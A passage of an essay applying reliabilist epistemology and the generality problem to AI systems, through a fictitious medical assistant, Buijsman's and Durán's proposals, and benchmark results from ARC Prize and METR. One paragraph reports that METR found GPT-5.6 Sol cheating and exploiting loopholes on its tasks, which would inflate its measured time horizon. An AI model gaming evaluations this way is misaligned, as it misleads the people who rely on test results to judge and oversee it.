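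The other repair is to ignore any feature that changes the rate by no more than a fixed margin. If the margin is 20 points, "being right" is irrelevant within pharmacology because it raises the rate by exactly 20, but "being wrong" is still relevant because it lowers the rate by 80. In any mixed class, the rate in either the true part or the false part differs from the rate for the whole class by at least 50 points, so the proof works for any margin below 50. A margin of 50 or more would block the proof in some cases, but the rule would then also ignore the difference between the assistant's 90% overall and its 55% on rare interactions.

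### Restoring Salmon's limit

Salmon's limit blocks the proof, because nobody can pick out the members of *T*⁺ without using the truth of the beliefs. But Dutant and Olsson argue that the rule still gives the wrong verdicts. They change the example so that Smith takes any tree with fairly large leaves to be a maple. This is a poor method, but Smith is right much more often when there are maples nearby. Being near a maple is a fact about the surroundings, much like good light, so it seems admissible. If it comes too close to mentioning the truth of the belief, "near DNA of a kind found only in maples" can replace it. Either feature may put Smith's belief in a reliable type, although a bad method produced it.

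Dutant and Olsson trace the trouble to Salmon's purpose, which was to find the probability of a single event given every relevant feature settled independently of the outcome. Applied to beliefs, his rule gives the probability that Smith will form a true belief in these particular circumstances. That probability can be high because the circumstances are lucky.

This is a serious objection to reliabilism, but a forecaster can accept it. Suppose a faulty assistant displays "treatment safe" for every patient, and that 70% of treatments across the hospital are safe, compared with 99% on one ward. A user who knows this should expect the assistant's next message on that ward to be true. Her forecast is sensible even though the assistant has not assessed anyone, but a reliabilist should not want to say that the assistant's procedure has become reliable.

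Salmon's limit also does not prevent the collapse when ordinary features determine the result. He points out that a determinist, who thinks earlier causes fix every event, must hold that a class is homogeneous only if all or none of its members have the result. Salmon himself rejected determinism. He thought no feature picks out the atoms in a radioactive sample that are more likely to decay in a given period, so the class of atoms in the sample can be homogeneous with a decay rate between 0% and 100%.

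An AI system need not involve any such chance. Suppose the medical assistant always gives the same answer to identically worded questions. The wording then determines the answer, and the facts about the drugs determine whether it is right. The class of answers to one exact question has a rate of 100% or 0%, however often people ask it, even though the description of the class does not mention truth. If the assistant varied its answers at random, the rate could lie in between, but the class would still contain answers to only one question.

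### Natural kinds

Another way to limit the features is to admit only natural kinds, which Dutant and Olsson understand as kinds that play a substantial part in a law of nature. Neither the true beliefs produced by some process nor the beliefs people form near maples are likely to form a natural kind. The restriction also suits Beebe's rule, which would select the broadest homogeneous kind, whereas Alston favoured the most specific one.

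Statistical relevance may not pick out a single class, because different sciences classify the same process differently. A psychologist and a neurologist might each find a broadest homogeneous kind for Smith's recognition of the tree, and the two kinds might have different members. Combining them would give a class that need not appear in any law. Using only the kinds of fundamental physics would not help either, because it is hard to see how a purely physical description could bear on whether a process generally leads to true beliefs.

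Lyons avoids part of this difficulty by admitting only parameters that figure in psychological laws. He also doesn't require his types to be homogeneous, so the collapse proof does not apply to his theory. The drawback is that his theory groups together beliefs that differ greatly in their chance of being true, as the nurse's two beliefs do.

### Kampa's version and Tolly's reply

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2017), accepts the collapse proof as a refutation of Beebe but thinks a different restriction can save the statistical approach. On his account, part of a type is admissible only if its problem, procedure and architecture, taken together, are narrower than those of the larger type. Suppose three of a type's five tokens produced true beliefs and two produced false ones. Beebe's rule divides the type into one with a rate of 100% and one with a rate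 of 0%. If all five tokens solve the same problem in the same way, Kampa's rule leaves the type whole, with a rate of 60%. His rule doesn't allow the type to be divided by date or by the truth of the belief, because neither makes the problem narrower.

Kampa argues that good light can help define a type, even though it is a condition outside the mind, because an information-processing problem depends partly on the inputs a system receives. If Smith sees a duck in sunshine and Jones sees one in fog, they receive different visual inputs. The inputs people receive in good conditions are a subset of all visual inputs, so seeing in good conditions is a narrower problem and forms an admissible type. Smith's belief can therefore be better justified than Jones's.

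Kampa also considers the objection that a problem and procedure could be so specific that only one token ever fits them. He answers that two people could solve exactly similar problems with exactly similar procedures and systems, so even the most specific type could have more than one instance.

In *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Tolly (2019) argues that these changes leave reliabilists no better off. On Tolly's view, Kampa's proposal either makes process types far too narrow or fails to show which beliefs are justified under reliabilism, depending on how one interprets it.

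We can test both interpretations on the medical assistant. Suppose first that any smaller set of inputs makes a narrower problem. Pharmacology questions are then a narrower problem than medical questions, and questions about the new drug are narrower still, so the rule again leads to the class with two right answers. The proof also applies again in a new form. If the assistant always answers a given question in the same way, the questions it answers correctly are a smaller set of inputs, and therefore a narrower problem, which it solves with a success rate of 100%. This type is repeatable, but that makes no difference because the assistant would be right every time.

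Kampa suggests making the inputs less specific by describing them in terms of the concepts a person has, so that someone who can't tell mauve from other purples receives the same input from mauve as from the others. This would prevent some divisions of the reference class. But a pharmacist with a separate concept for every drug could still distinguish all the questions in the assistant's record, and it is hard to see why the assistant's inputs would be less specific than the pharmacist's.

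If only some smaller sets of inputs make a narrower problem, Kampa needs a way to tell which ones do. Dutant and Olsson had already raised this difficulty for Beebe. Smith may be identifying the species of a tree, identifying the species of this particular tree, or finding out whether there are any maples nearby. Similarly, the assistant may be answering a medical question or checking for a rare interaction. Choosing between these descriptions raises the generality problem again, for problems instead of processes.

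### What a restriction would have to do

A hospital could prevent the collapse without assuming which claims are true by choosing a short list of features, such as the topic of the question and the age of the patient, before looking at any results. The classes would then keep rates between 0% and 100%, unless some combination of these features happened to pick out only right answers or only wrong ones.

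The rate for the new answer would then depend on the choice of list. It would be 80% if the list stopped at broad topics and 100% if it included the drug's name. Statistical relevance can only show which of the listed features matter, so the features on the list have to be chosen on other grounds.

A forecaster can choose a list of features for practical reasons, including those that have mattered in similar systems and leaving out those for which she has too few cases. A reliabilist needs a list that explains why Smith's belief is justified, and he can't choose one on the grounds that it gives the verdicts he wants. Psychological laws could supply a principled list, but he would have to accept types as coarse as Lyons's. None of the restrictions that Salmon, Beebe and Kampa propose both stops the division at a sensible point and gives a reason for stopping there.

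The test is more useful for rejecting a class than for choosing one. The gap between the assistant's overall rate and its rate for rare interactions is too large to be explained by the small sample. This shows that the class of all medical answers is too broad for a question about a rare interaction, even if nobody can say which class is exactly right.

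## Measuring an AI system's reliability over cases like the one at hand

A reliabilist can also leave a process type broad and count only some of its cases, which make up the type's range of evaluation. For the medical assistant, an obvious range is the set of cases that resemble the new one. But the nurse read the same line about both patients, while the assistant had two very different files. Whether her two cases resemble each other therefore depends on whose process the theory assesses.

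### Whose process counts

According to Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, Sanford Goldberg's book *Relying on Others* holds that when someone believes what a speaker tells her, the process behind her belief includes the thinking that led the speaker to say it. Most reliabilists assume instead that the process takes place inside the believer's head. Suppose Ann believes an honest expert, while Ben believes a liar who happens to say something true. Ann and Ben do the same thing and both end up with true beliefs, but only Ann has knowledge. Goldberg explains this by saying that Ben's process includes the liar's thinking and is therefore unreliable, so his belief isn't even justified.

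Goldberg compares testimony with memory. A perfect memory preserves a careless guess as faithfully as a careful observation, so a reliabilist has to ask how the person first formed the belief she remembers. Gerken objects that the person who remembers a careless guess at least made it herself, whereas the liar's thinking is not Ben's. He also discusses Frederick Schmitt's example of two doctors, one who tests a patient for strep throat and another who only appears to run the test and guesses. The two patients seem equally justified in believing what they hear. Gerken prefers the view that a listener like Ben can be justified and still lack knowledge.

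Goldberg doesn't extend the process into mere mechanisms such as clocks, and *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (Goldberg 2012) defends treating them differently from people. It therefore matters whether an AI system is more like a speaker or a clock. In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Wheeler (2020) argues that speakers, unlike instruments, can deceive, and that some robots count as speakers because engineers can design them to deceive. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) denies that the beliefs people acquire from such systems are either testimony-based or instrument-based. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) presumes that current systems lack the intentions that most definitions of testimony require, but recommends reasoning about them as if they were human speakers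 where the comparison helps.

Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, makes the label less important by letting the process include work done by technology, such as a search engine. This seems to me the better approach for measuring reliability, because nearly all the errors in the nurse's beliefs come from the assistant and would be just as frequent whether or not it could deceive anyone. But extending the process doesn't tell us which of the assistant's cases to count, and Gerken notes that Goldberg sets the generality problem aside.

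A patient who hears the result from the nurse depends on both the nurse and the AI assistant. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore assess the human and the AI system together when a third party must decide whether to accept their joint answer. If the nurse sometimes overrules the assistant, the patient needs the record of her final decisions, which may be better or worse than the assistant's record.

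### The argument for a smaller range

In 2024, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued that reliabilists should measure the reliability of every process, including AI systems, over a limited range of cases. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) quotes Buijsman's central claim that assessing a process requires a method for determining its range of evaluation. Buijsman simplifies each process token to a pair consisting of the system's input and its output. The user sees only the output and believes it.

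He argues that almost every machine-learning system is unreliable over all its possible inputs. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values, and many possible grids show only static. A classifier without an option for "I don't know" has to name an object anyway. Classifiers of the time also made mistakes on realistic pictures. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) tested one on vehicles in many poses. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with 100% confidence, but it took a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned bus for a snowplough. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. Other researchers found that changing one pixel could change the answer, and that a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel could be classified as a banana. These results are several years old and don't show how current systems would do on the same pictures.

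Systems can also become unreliable because the world changes. Some models forecast product demand accurately before the covid-19 pandemic but failed when people suddenly started buying masks and hand gel. Fraud detectors had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but such purchases were no longer suspicious during the pandemic.

Buijsman nevertheless thinks that people can get justified beliefs from such systems. Image recognition helps cars drive fairly well on motorways, and a simple model can predict house prices better than people can, provided the houses are of the kinds in its training data. If these beliefs are justified, a reliabilist must either define the process type more narrowly or count fewer of its cases. Buijsman rejects narrower types because rules based on the user's thinking put all of a system's outputs under one type, while Beebe's rule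 makes reliability the same as truth, so he concludes that fewer cases must be counted.

The static images add little to this argument. Nobody sends them to a classifier, so a reliabilist who counts only the inputs a system actually receives can ignore them. Buijsman has a better example in Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of programs that classify faces by gender, where accuracy was about 99% for white men but only 65.3% in the worst case. If half the faces a program receives belong to white men and half to the group it handles worst, its overall accuracy is about 82%, below the user's threshold of 85%. A reliabilist who counts all those faces has to call the program unreliable even when it classifies a white man, although it almost never misclassifies white men. Counting only similar faces avoids this.

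### Similar inputs

To say which inputs are similar, Buijsman suggests a distance measure, a formula that gives a number for how far apart two inputs are. His example comes from Wachter and colleagues (2017), whose measure helps to find the nearest input that would have received a different output, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval. For two inputs *x* and *x*′ with features *k*, the distance is

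Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The numerator is the difference between the two inputs on one feature. The denominator, the median absolute deviation, measures how much that feature usually varies. To compute it, we find the feature's median, then take the median of everyone's distance from it. Dividing by this deviation keeps income, which varies by thousands, from outweighing age, which varies by decades.

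Suppose the median absolute deviation among a hospital's patients is 10 years for age and 2 for the number of drugs they take. The new patient is 70 and takes eight drugs. A past patient who was 75 and took eight drugs is at a distance of 5/10 + 0/2 = 0.5. Another who was 70 and took four drugs is at 0/10 + 4/2 = 2. If the hospital counts only cases within a distance of 1, the range includes the 75-year-old but not the patient on four drugs.

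Buijsman restricts the range further to plausible changes, so photographs of faces with a third eye don't count. He compares his idea with Timothy Williamson's account of safety from error, on which a person is safe in believing something only if she doesn't believe it falsely in any close case. Buijsman also looks at close cases, but he allows errors in some of them because he is concerned with justification, not knowledge.

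This approach separates the nurse's two beliefs, which the rules based on her thinking could not do. The file on the common antibiotic resembles many files that the assistant handled correctly, while the file on the rare combination resembles those it often got wrong. But this depends on treating the file as the input. If the process takes place only in the nurse's head, its input is the line on the screen, which is identical in both cases. So Buijsman needs something like Michaelian's extended process, and anyone who thinks Schmitt's two patients are equally justified will probably think the same of the nurse's two beliefs.

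### Similar contents

Buijsman also restricts the range by the system's output. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers were good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but bad at screens and printers. They scored each answer, rewarding confidence in right answers and penalising confidence in wrong ones, and averaged the scores for each label. If a classifier labels an image "hammer", its record with hammers seems more relevant than its record with printers.

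A classifier's record with hammers can mean how often it is right when it outputs "hammer" (precision) or how often it outputs "hammer" when a hammer is present (recall). Buijsman wants the range of cases to include both those in which the system gives a similar output and those in which it should have. The three rates for the assistant's 1,000 lines about treatments are as follows.

| Content | Right when it says so | Says so when it is so | Right over both sets of cases |
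|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment safe | 552 of 600 (92%) | 552 of 604 (91.4%) | 552 of 652 (84.7%) |
| Treatment unsafe | 348 of 400 (87%) | 348 of 396 (87.9%) | 348 of 448 (77.7%) |

The last column combines the two sets of cases without counting any case twice. For "treatment safe", it contains the 600 lines that gave that answer and the 52 safe treatments that the assistant called unsafe. Both rates in this column fall below 85%, even though the assistant is right 90% of the time and passes the threshold in every other column. When there are only two possible answers, each error is a false claim of one and a failure to give the other, so it lowers both rates in the last column, while a correct line raises only one.

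The difference can be much larger. Suppose an assistant reads 100 files, ten of which describe unsafe treatments. It says "unsafe" four times and is right each time, but it misses the other six. Its rate for "unsafe" over Buijsman's combined range is 40%. A nurse who reads "unsafe" should still take it seriously, because every such line has been right. To decide whether to believe a line, she needs the rate for lines that say the same thing. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the assistant to catch dangerous treatments needs the 40% rate.

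Buijsman includes the missed cases because he is assessing whether the process can recognise something, and a bird that recognises its parents only occasionally isn't good at recognising them. That is reasonable to assess, but whether this belief is likely to be true is a different question.

### Multiplying by adding

Any theory that narrows the range of cases risks narrowing it to those a process gets right. Lyons's example of a person who "multiplies" by adding illustrates this risk. For positive whole numbers, the method gives the right answer only when *mn* = *m* + *n*. This is equivalent to (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) = 1, so both numbers must be 2. If the range contained only the problem 2 × 2, the method would be perfectly reliable, and the theory would wrongly count that answer as justified.

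Buijsman agrees with Lyons that it isn't, and sets two conditions on the range. It needs a minimum size, and nobody may choose it by looking at where the process succeeds. With these conditions, his proposal passes the test. If the range contains every problem with factors from 1 to 3, the person gets one of nine right. If we restrict it by content to problems where she answers 4 or should answer 4, it contains 2 × 2, 1 × 3, 3 × 1, 1 × 4 and 4 × 1, and she gets one of five right. The verdict is the same for any range of reasonable size, so Buijsman doesn't need to specify an exact size here.

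### Barns and luck

David Henderson and Terence Horgan argue against measuring reliability over a local range by imagining two people in a district full of barn facades. Athena has long experience of barns but is fooled by many of the facades. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. This happens to be true in the district. Athena seems justified and Fortuna doesn't, even though only Fortuna's method works perfectly there. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process should be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds.

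Peter Graham replies that this demands too much even of perception. Some birds recognise their mates by beak colour alone, which works well where they live but would fail in many other environments. He thinks Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified because her method is reliable only by luck, and Athena's are justified because hers is reliable under normal conditions and not by accident.

Buijsman requires that reliability not be accidental, although he leaves a full account of this requirement for later work. He points out that his measure concerns what buildings look like, not where they stand. A change of colour is a small change, so barns that aren't yellow probably belong to Fortuna's range, and she fails to recognise them. He finds Athena's case harder. If the district is large and varied enough to fill the whole range, he accepts that her beliefs there are unjustified, though she may not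 be to blame for them.

Athena's case shows a gap in the proposal, because a distance measure determines which inputs belong to the range but not how much each one counts. A barn and a perfect facade look the same from the road, so the distance between them is zero, and Athena's rate depends on how many of each there are. To get those numbers, we have to choose a district, a country or some other population in which to count them. The same problem arises for the medical assistant when two patients have identical files but one has an unrecorded allergy. The right rate for that file depends on how common such allergies are among the patients we count, and the distance measure doesn't determine which patients to count.

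### Normal conditions

Graham's own theory already limits the range of relevant conditions. He holds that a process should be reliable in the conditions in which it acquired its function, whether by natural selection or by learning. Young birds that recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak are reliable in the nest, and mistaking painted cardboard for a parent in a laboratory doesn't count against them.

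A machine-learning system gets its abilities from training, but defining its normal conditions as those its training data cover can exclude ordinary conditions that developers left out. In one study, a classifier misread stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a few strips of black and white tape on them. Its training examples didn't include such signs, but taped signs are hardly abnormal on a real street. Buijsman attributes the error to training data that failed to cover the normal environment, rather than to an abnormal road.

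The designers' intentions don't work either. Designers may hope for far more than a system can do, or they may underestimate it. Buijsman thinks that OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, handled more language tasks than its designers expected. It would be odd if users couldn't justifiably rely on it for a task just because nobody had planned for that task. An everyday idea of normality fails for the face classifiers, because the faces they misclassified were normal.

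Buijsman still uses training to explain why a system's success in some cases is no accident. This seems right for a classifier trained mostly on white men's faces, but that training explains its success with other white men only if we already know in what respects the new faces have to resemble the old ones.

### Whether the problem comes back

A similarity measure still requires a choice of class. Suppose a measure treats two medical answers as more similar the more of three topics they share: pharmacology, a rare interaction, and the new drug. With a generous cut-off, the range for the assistant's new claim contains all 1,000 checked answers. With stricter cut-offs it contains 200, then 20, then two. These are the four original classes, whose rates lead to opposite verdicts. A minimum size excludes the class with two answers, but Buijsman says only that ranges should be reasonably large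 and not too large.

The choice of features and their weights matters as much as the cut-off. In the earlier calculation, four drugs counted for as much as 20 years of age, because the formula divides each difference by that feature's usual variation. This conventional step puts the features on a common scale, but it doesn't reflect how much each one affects the assistant's accuracy. If an extra drug causes many more errors than an extra decade of age, the hospital ought to give the number of drugs more weight. But choosing the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones would violate Buijsman's condition that nobody selects the range by its reliability. With enough features, it would also cause the same collapse as Beebe's rule. The hospital could estimate the weights from a different system's errors, but it would have to decide which system was similar enough.

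Similarity is even harder to measure between texts than between photographs. Photographs have a fixed grid of pixels, and people broadly agree on which faces look alike. Comparing the spelling of questions groups them badly. Questions about a dose of 5 mg and a dose of 50 mg differ by one character, but one may describe a routine treatment and the other an overdose. The same question in English and Portuguese may share hardly any words. Engineers often use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and then compare the lists, which captures more of the meaning. But the neighbours of a question can depend on which model they use. One model might put a question about the new drug next to questions about older drugs of the same family, and another might put it next to questions about other recent approvals. Buijsman's proposal includes no criterion for choosing between them.

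His approach does improve on a list of classes when a case has two relevant features, as with a pharmacology answer that cites a source. The rule "take the narrower one" doesn't settle which class to use there. A distance measure combines the two features, so the answer has just one set of neighbours once someone has fixed the weights and the cut-off. A user can also try several reasonable measures and see whether the verdict changes. For the rare interaction, ranges of 200 and 20 both give rates below 85%, so she should check the answer whichever range she uses. If the verdict does change, she at least knows that her trust depends on a choice she can't fully defend.

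### Reliability for a task

Juan Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, limits reliability to a particular task. As Ferrario and colleagues state it, a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. For prediction, they define a task by its possible inputs, its possible outputs and a way of scoring errors.

The evidence for a system's reliability includes more than its accuracy. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán sorts this evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into technical performance, the system's use of scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and scrutiny by the communities that accept or reject its results. Confidence in a microscope similarly comes from the laws of optics and its users' training, as well as from past observations.

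Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a 2016 program that classified photographs of people as "criminal" or "non-criminal". Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built it from about 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which is the chance that it ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. Durán reads this as about 95% correct classifications, but the actual share could be lower. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the pictures. Durán still calls the program unreliable, because it used no concept of crime and had no connection with what psychologists, economists and lawyers know about crime.

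A reliabilist can accept this verdict for two reasons. First, the lack of any plausible link between faces and crime may be evidence that the score would drop on other photographs, and Durán himself doubts that it would stay as high on a larger and more varied set. On this reading, the indicators help to estimate the rate of correct answers over a wider range of cases. Second, a system might need good indicators to be reliable at all. A program that really was right about 95% of all faces would then still be unreliable if it had no scientific basis. That is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. I find the first reading more convincing, and it also makes the indicators useful to someone with only a few checked claims in the relevant range.

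Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations agreed with those of local doctors. This disagreement shows that the program's record in American hospitals was a poor guide to how useful it would be elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the program was wrong, since the local doctors may have followed different guidelines or made mistakes.

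Tying reliability to a task leaves open how broadly to describe the task, just as Kampa's rule left open how broadly to describe an information-processing problem. Ferrario and colleagues recognise that a good overall figure can hide failures in subgroups. They count separate results for relevant subgroups among the indicators, but someone still has to decide which subgroups are relevant.

### Rare but serious errors

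All these proposals measure reliability by how often a process is right. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, objected in a 2020 talk that some errors matter out of proportion to their number. Durán calls these errors statistically insignificant but serious. Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs has an excellent record and then names an innocent person. One error hardly changes the rate, but according to Durán, Humphreys thinks it can be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Another example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store.

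Durán replies with four conditions for keeping or withdrawing confidence in a system after such an error.

1. Run the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been bad luck.
2. Suspend confidence when the conditions change, as when people start wearing masks in front of a face-recognition system, and restore it when the old conditions return or someone adapts the system.
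3. Replace an indicator when a better one is available. A score based on facial features should give way to measures that agree with accepted theories of crime.
4. Let the relevant community examine critical outputs and overrule earlier judgements about the system's reliability.

Running the system again can help find the cause of an error, but it is a weak reason for keeping confidence in it. If the medical assistant gives a dangerous answer at random once in every 1,000 runs, two runs will almost never repeat it. At 10,000 answers a day, it would still give about ten dangerous ones. Durán also concedes that repeating the conditions isn't always possible or sensible, as with a rocket launch.

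Part of Humphreys's objection is about how much harm errors do, not how often they occur, and the user can deal with it by raising her threshold. Her 85% threshold was based on losing 100 units if she acts on a wrong answer. If she would lose 10,000 instead, and checking still loses her 15, the threshold rises to 99.85%. The assistant's reliability is then no longer high enough for her purpose, though it hasn't changed.

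A serious error can also be evidence that a system may be less reliable in similar cases. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Durán describes the system as reliable for everyone else, but it could make the same mistake about anyone whose pets take controlled drugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is right about 990 of 1,000 patients, and that 20 of the 1,000 have such pets. If eight of its ten errors concern those 20, it is right about only 60% of them. A local range of evaluation, which covers only patients like Kathryn, explains why the overall 99% is a poor reason to believe the system's assessment of her.

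Durán responds to Kathryn's case by saying that doctors should have compared her NarxCare score with her medical history. That would have protected her, but the process that deserved confidence would then have been the doctor and the software together. The software alone would have been no more accurate about people with sick pets.

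## How AI reliability changes with set-up, domain, difficulty and novelty

In the fictitious record, the medical assistant's reliability falls from 90% to 55% as the class narrows from all medical answers to rare drug interactions. Measurements of real AI systems show changes at least as large when someone alters the software around a model, or when the task is on a different subject, takes more work or is less like the model's training data.

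A user can use such a difference only if she can tell which class a new claim belongs to before she knows whether the claim is true. This observability test is stricter than Salmon's limit, which excludes only features that depend on the result. Salmon would admit the rarity of a drug interaction as a feature, because it doesn't depend on the assistant's answer. But the class passes the observability test only for someone who knows the patient's drugs, such as the prescribing doctor, and not for the nurse. A class is also of little use if placing a claim in it takes as much work as checking the claim.

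### Set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it reasons before acting.

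| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Scores differ across effort levels by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only three with the Provider Adapter. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how few actions a player needs, so these scores aren't pure success rates.

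The two columns suit different purposes, and neither gives Astra's true score. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so its scores are better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter includes features that OpenAI designed for Astra, so its scores are a better guide for someone who will use the model with those features. ARC Prize reports both for these reasons. A user whose software discards the model's reasoning after each step should expect results closer to the Standard column, at least on tasks like these games.

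People easily lose track of the harness when they repeat a score. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW made the same comparison before its *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI had already complained about the effect of the harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with the same two settings, preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similar effect.

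Other changes of set-up matter much less. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. After METR moved its tests to a different software framework, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the old and new frameworks on the same tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old framework and 270 with the new one, a small difference given how uncertain both estimates are. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old framework. A user therefore can't assume that earlier results will hold, or fail to hold, in a new set-up until somebody has run the same tasks on both.

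The result can also depend on how testers score the runs. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

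METR could instead have left those runs out, but it would have lost data from some of its most informative tasks. The class of remaining runs would also have failed the observability test, because a user about to start a task can't know whether the model will cheat on it. Her run therefore belongs to the class of all runs. If a result obtained by cheating is useless to her, METR's normal rule gives the rate she needs.

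The set-up usually passes the observability test because it is fixed before anyone asks the question, but the user may need the supplier's help to find out what it is. She can see the product's name and perhaps the effort level, but often not whether the software preserves earlier reasoning, and the supplier can change that without renaming the product.

### Domain

A question's subject is easier to observe, because the wording usually reveals it. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with a two-hour horizon on these tasks can't necessarily do other intellectual work that takes a person two hours. METR found that horizons in other domains had grown similarly but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several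 orders of magnitude. A horizon of five hours is two orders of magnitude longer than one of three minutes.

Differences in subject may also explain why Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly did better on some of METR's longer tasks than on shorter ones, which should be easier. According to comments on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, an online post about METR's estimate for that model, it solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to 16 hours. The two-to-four-hour group consisted mostly of cybersecurity tasks. If Opus 4.5 is weak at cybersecurity, its success rate on that group is a poor guide to how it would do on a three-hour job in ordinary programming.

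The sample is too small to settle this. METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so it must have had fewer between two and four. If there were eight and the model solved two, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 3% to 65%, which easily includes the rate for the longer tasks.

Accuracy by subject can mislead even when the sample is large. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, examined how Llama-3.1-405B, an older model from Meta, answered 3,785 questions that depended mainly on knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that its accuracy would fall below 40% on a test with 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, so it must have got at least 67% of the other 3,086 right. The scores would differ because the second test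 has a larger share of hard questions, even though the subject and the model are the same.

The same thing can happen when one test covers several subjects. If a model scores 80% in history and 60% in chemistry, it may know less chemistry, or the chemistry questions may be harder. Zhou and colleagues object to the usual charts of accuracy by domain for this reason. They compare subjects at equal difficulty instead, and find that the pattern varies between models. The largest models do best on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gain most in logic and quantitative reasoning. A gap between two subjects in one model's record is therefore weak evidence of the same gap in another's.

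A user can nearly always tell a question's subject before seeing the answer, but the subject leaves out much of what determines how often the assistant is right, as it did for the assistant's pharmacology answers.

### Difficulty measured by human time

One way to choose a reference class is to sort questions by how hard people find them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on the language models of the time in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but there was no range of easy questions on which they reliably made none, so a question's apparent easiness did not by itself justify trust. The newer models in the study also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering. Current systems make far fewer errors on easy questions.

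METR measures difficulty by the time a task takes a skilled person, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. It then runs an AI system several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. For a task that takes a person a time *t*, the curve is

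*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, and *k* determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

Before the January 2026 update, METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. At 80% success the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so (27/289)ᵏ = 1/4, which gives *k* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.585, or about 1.5.

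| Time the task takes a person | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% (METR's estimate) |
| 1 hour | 71% |
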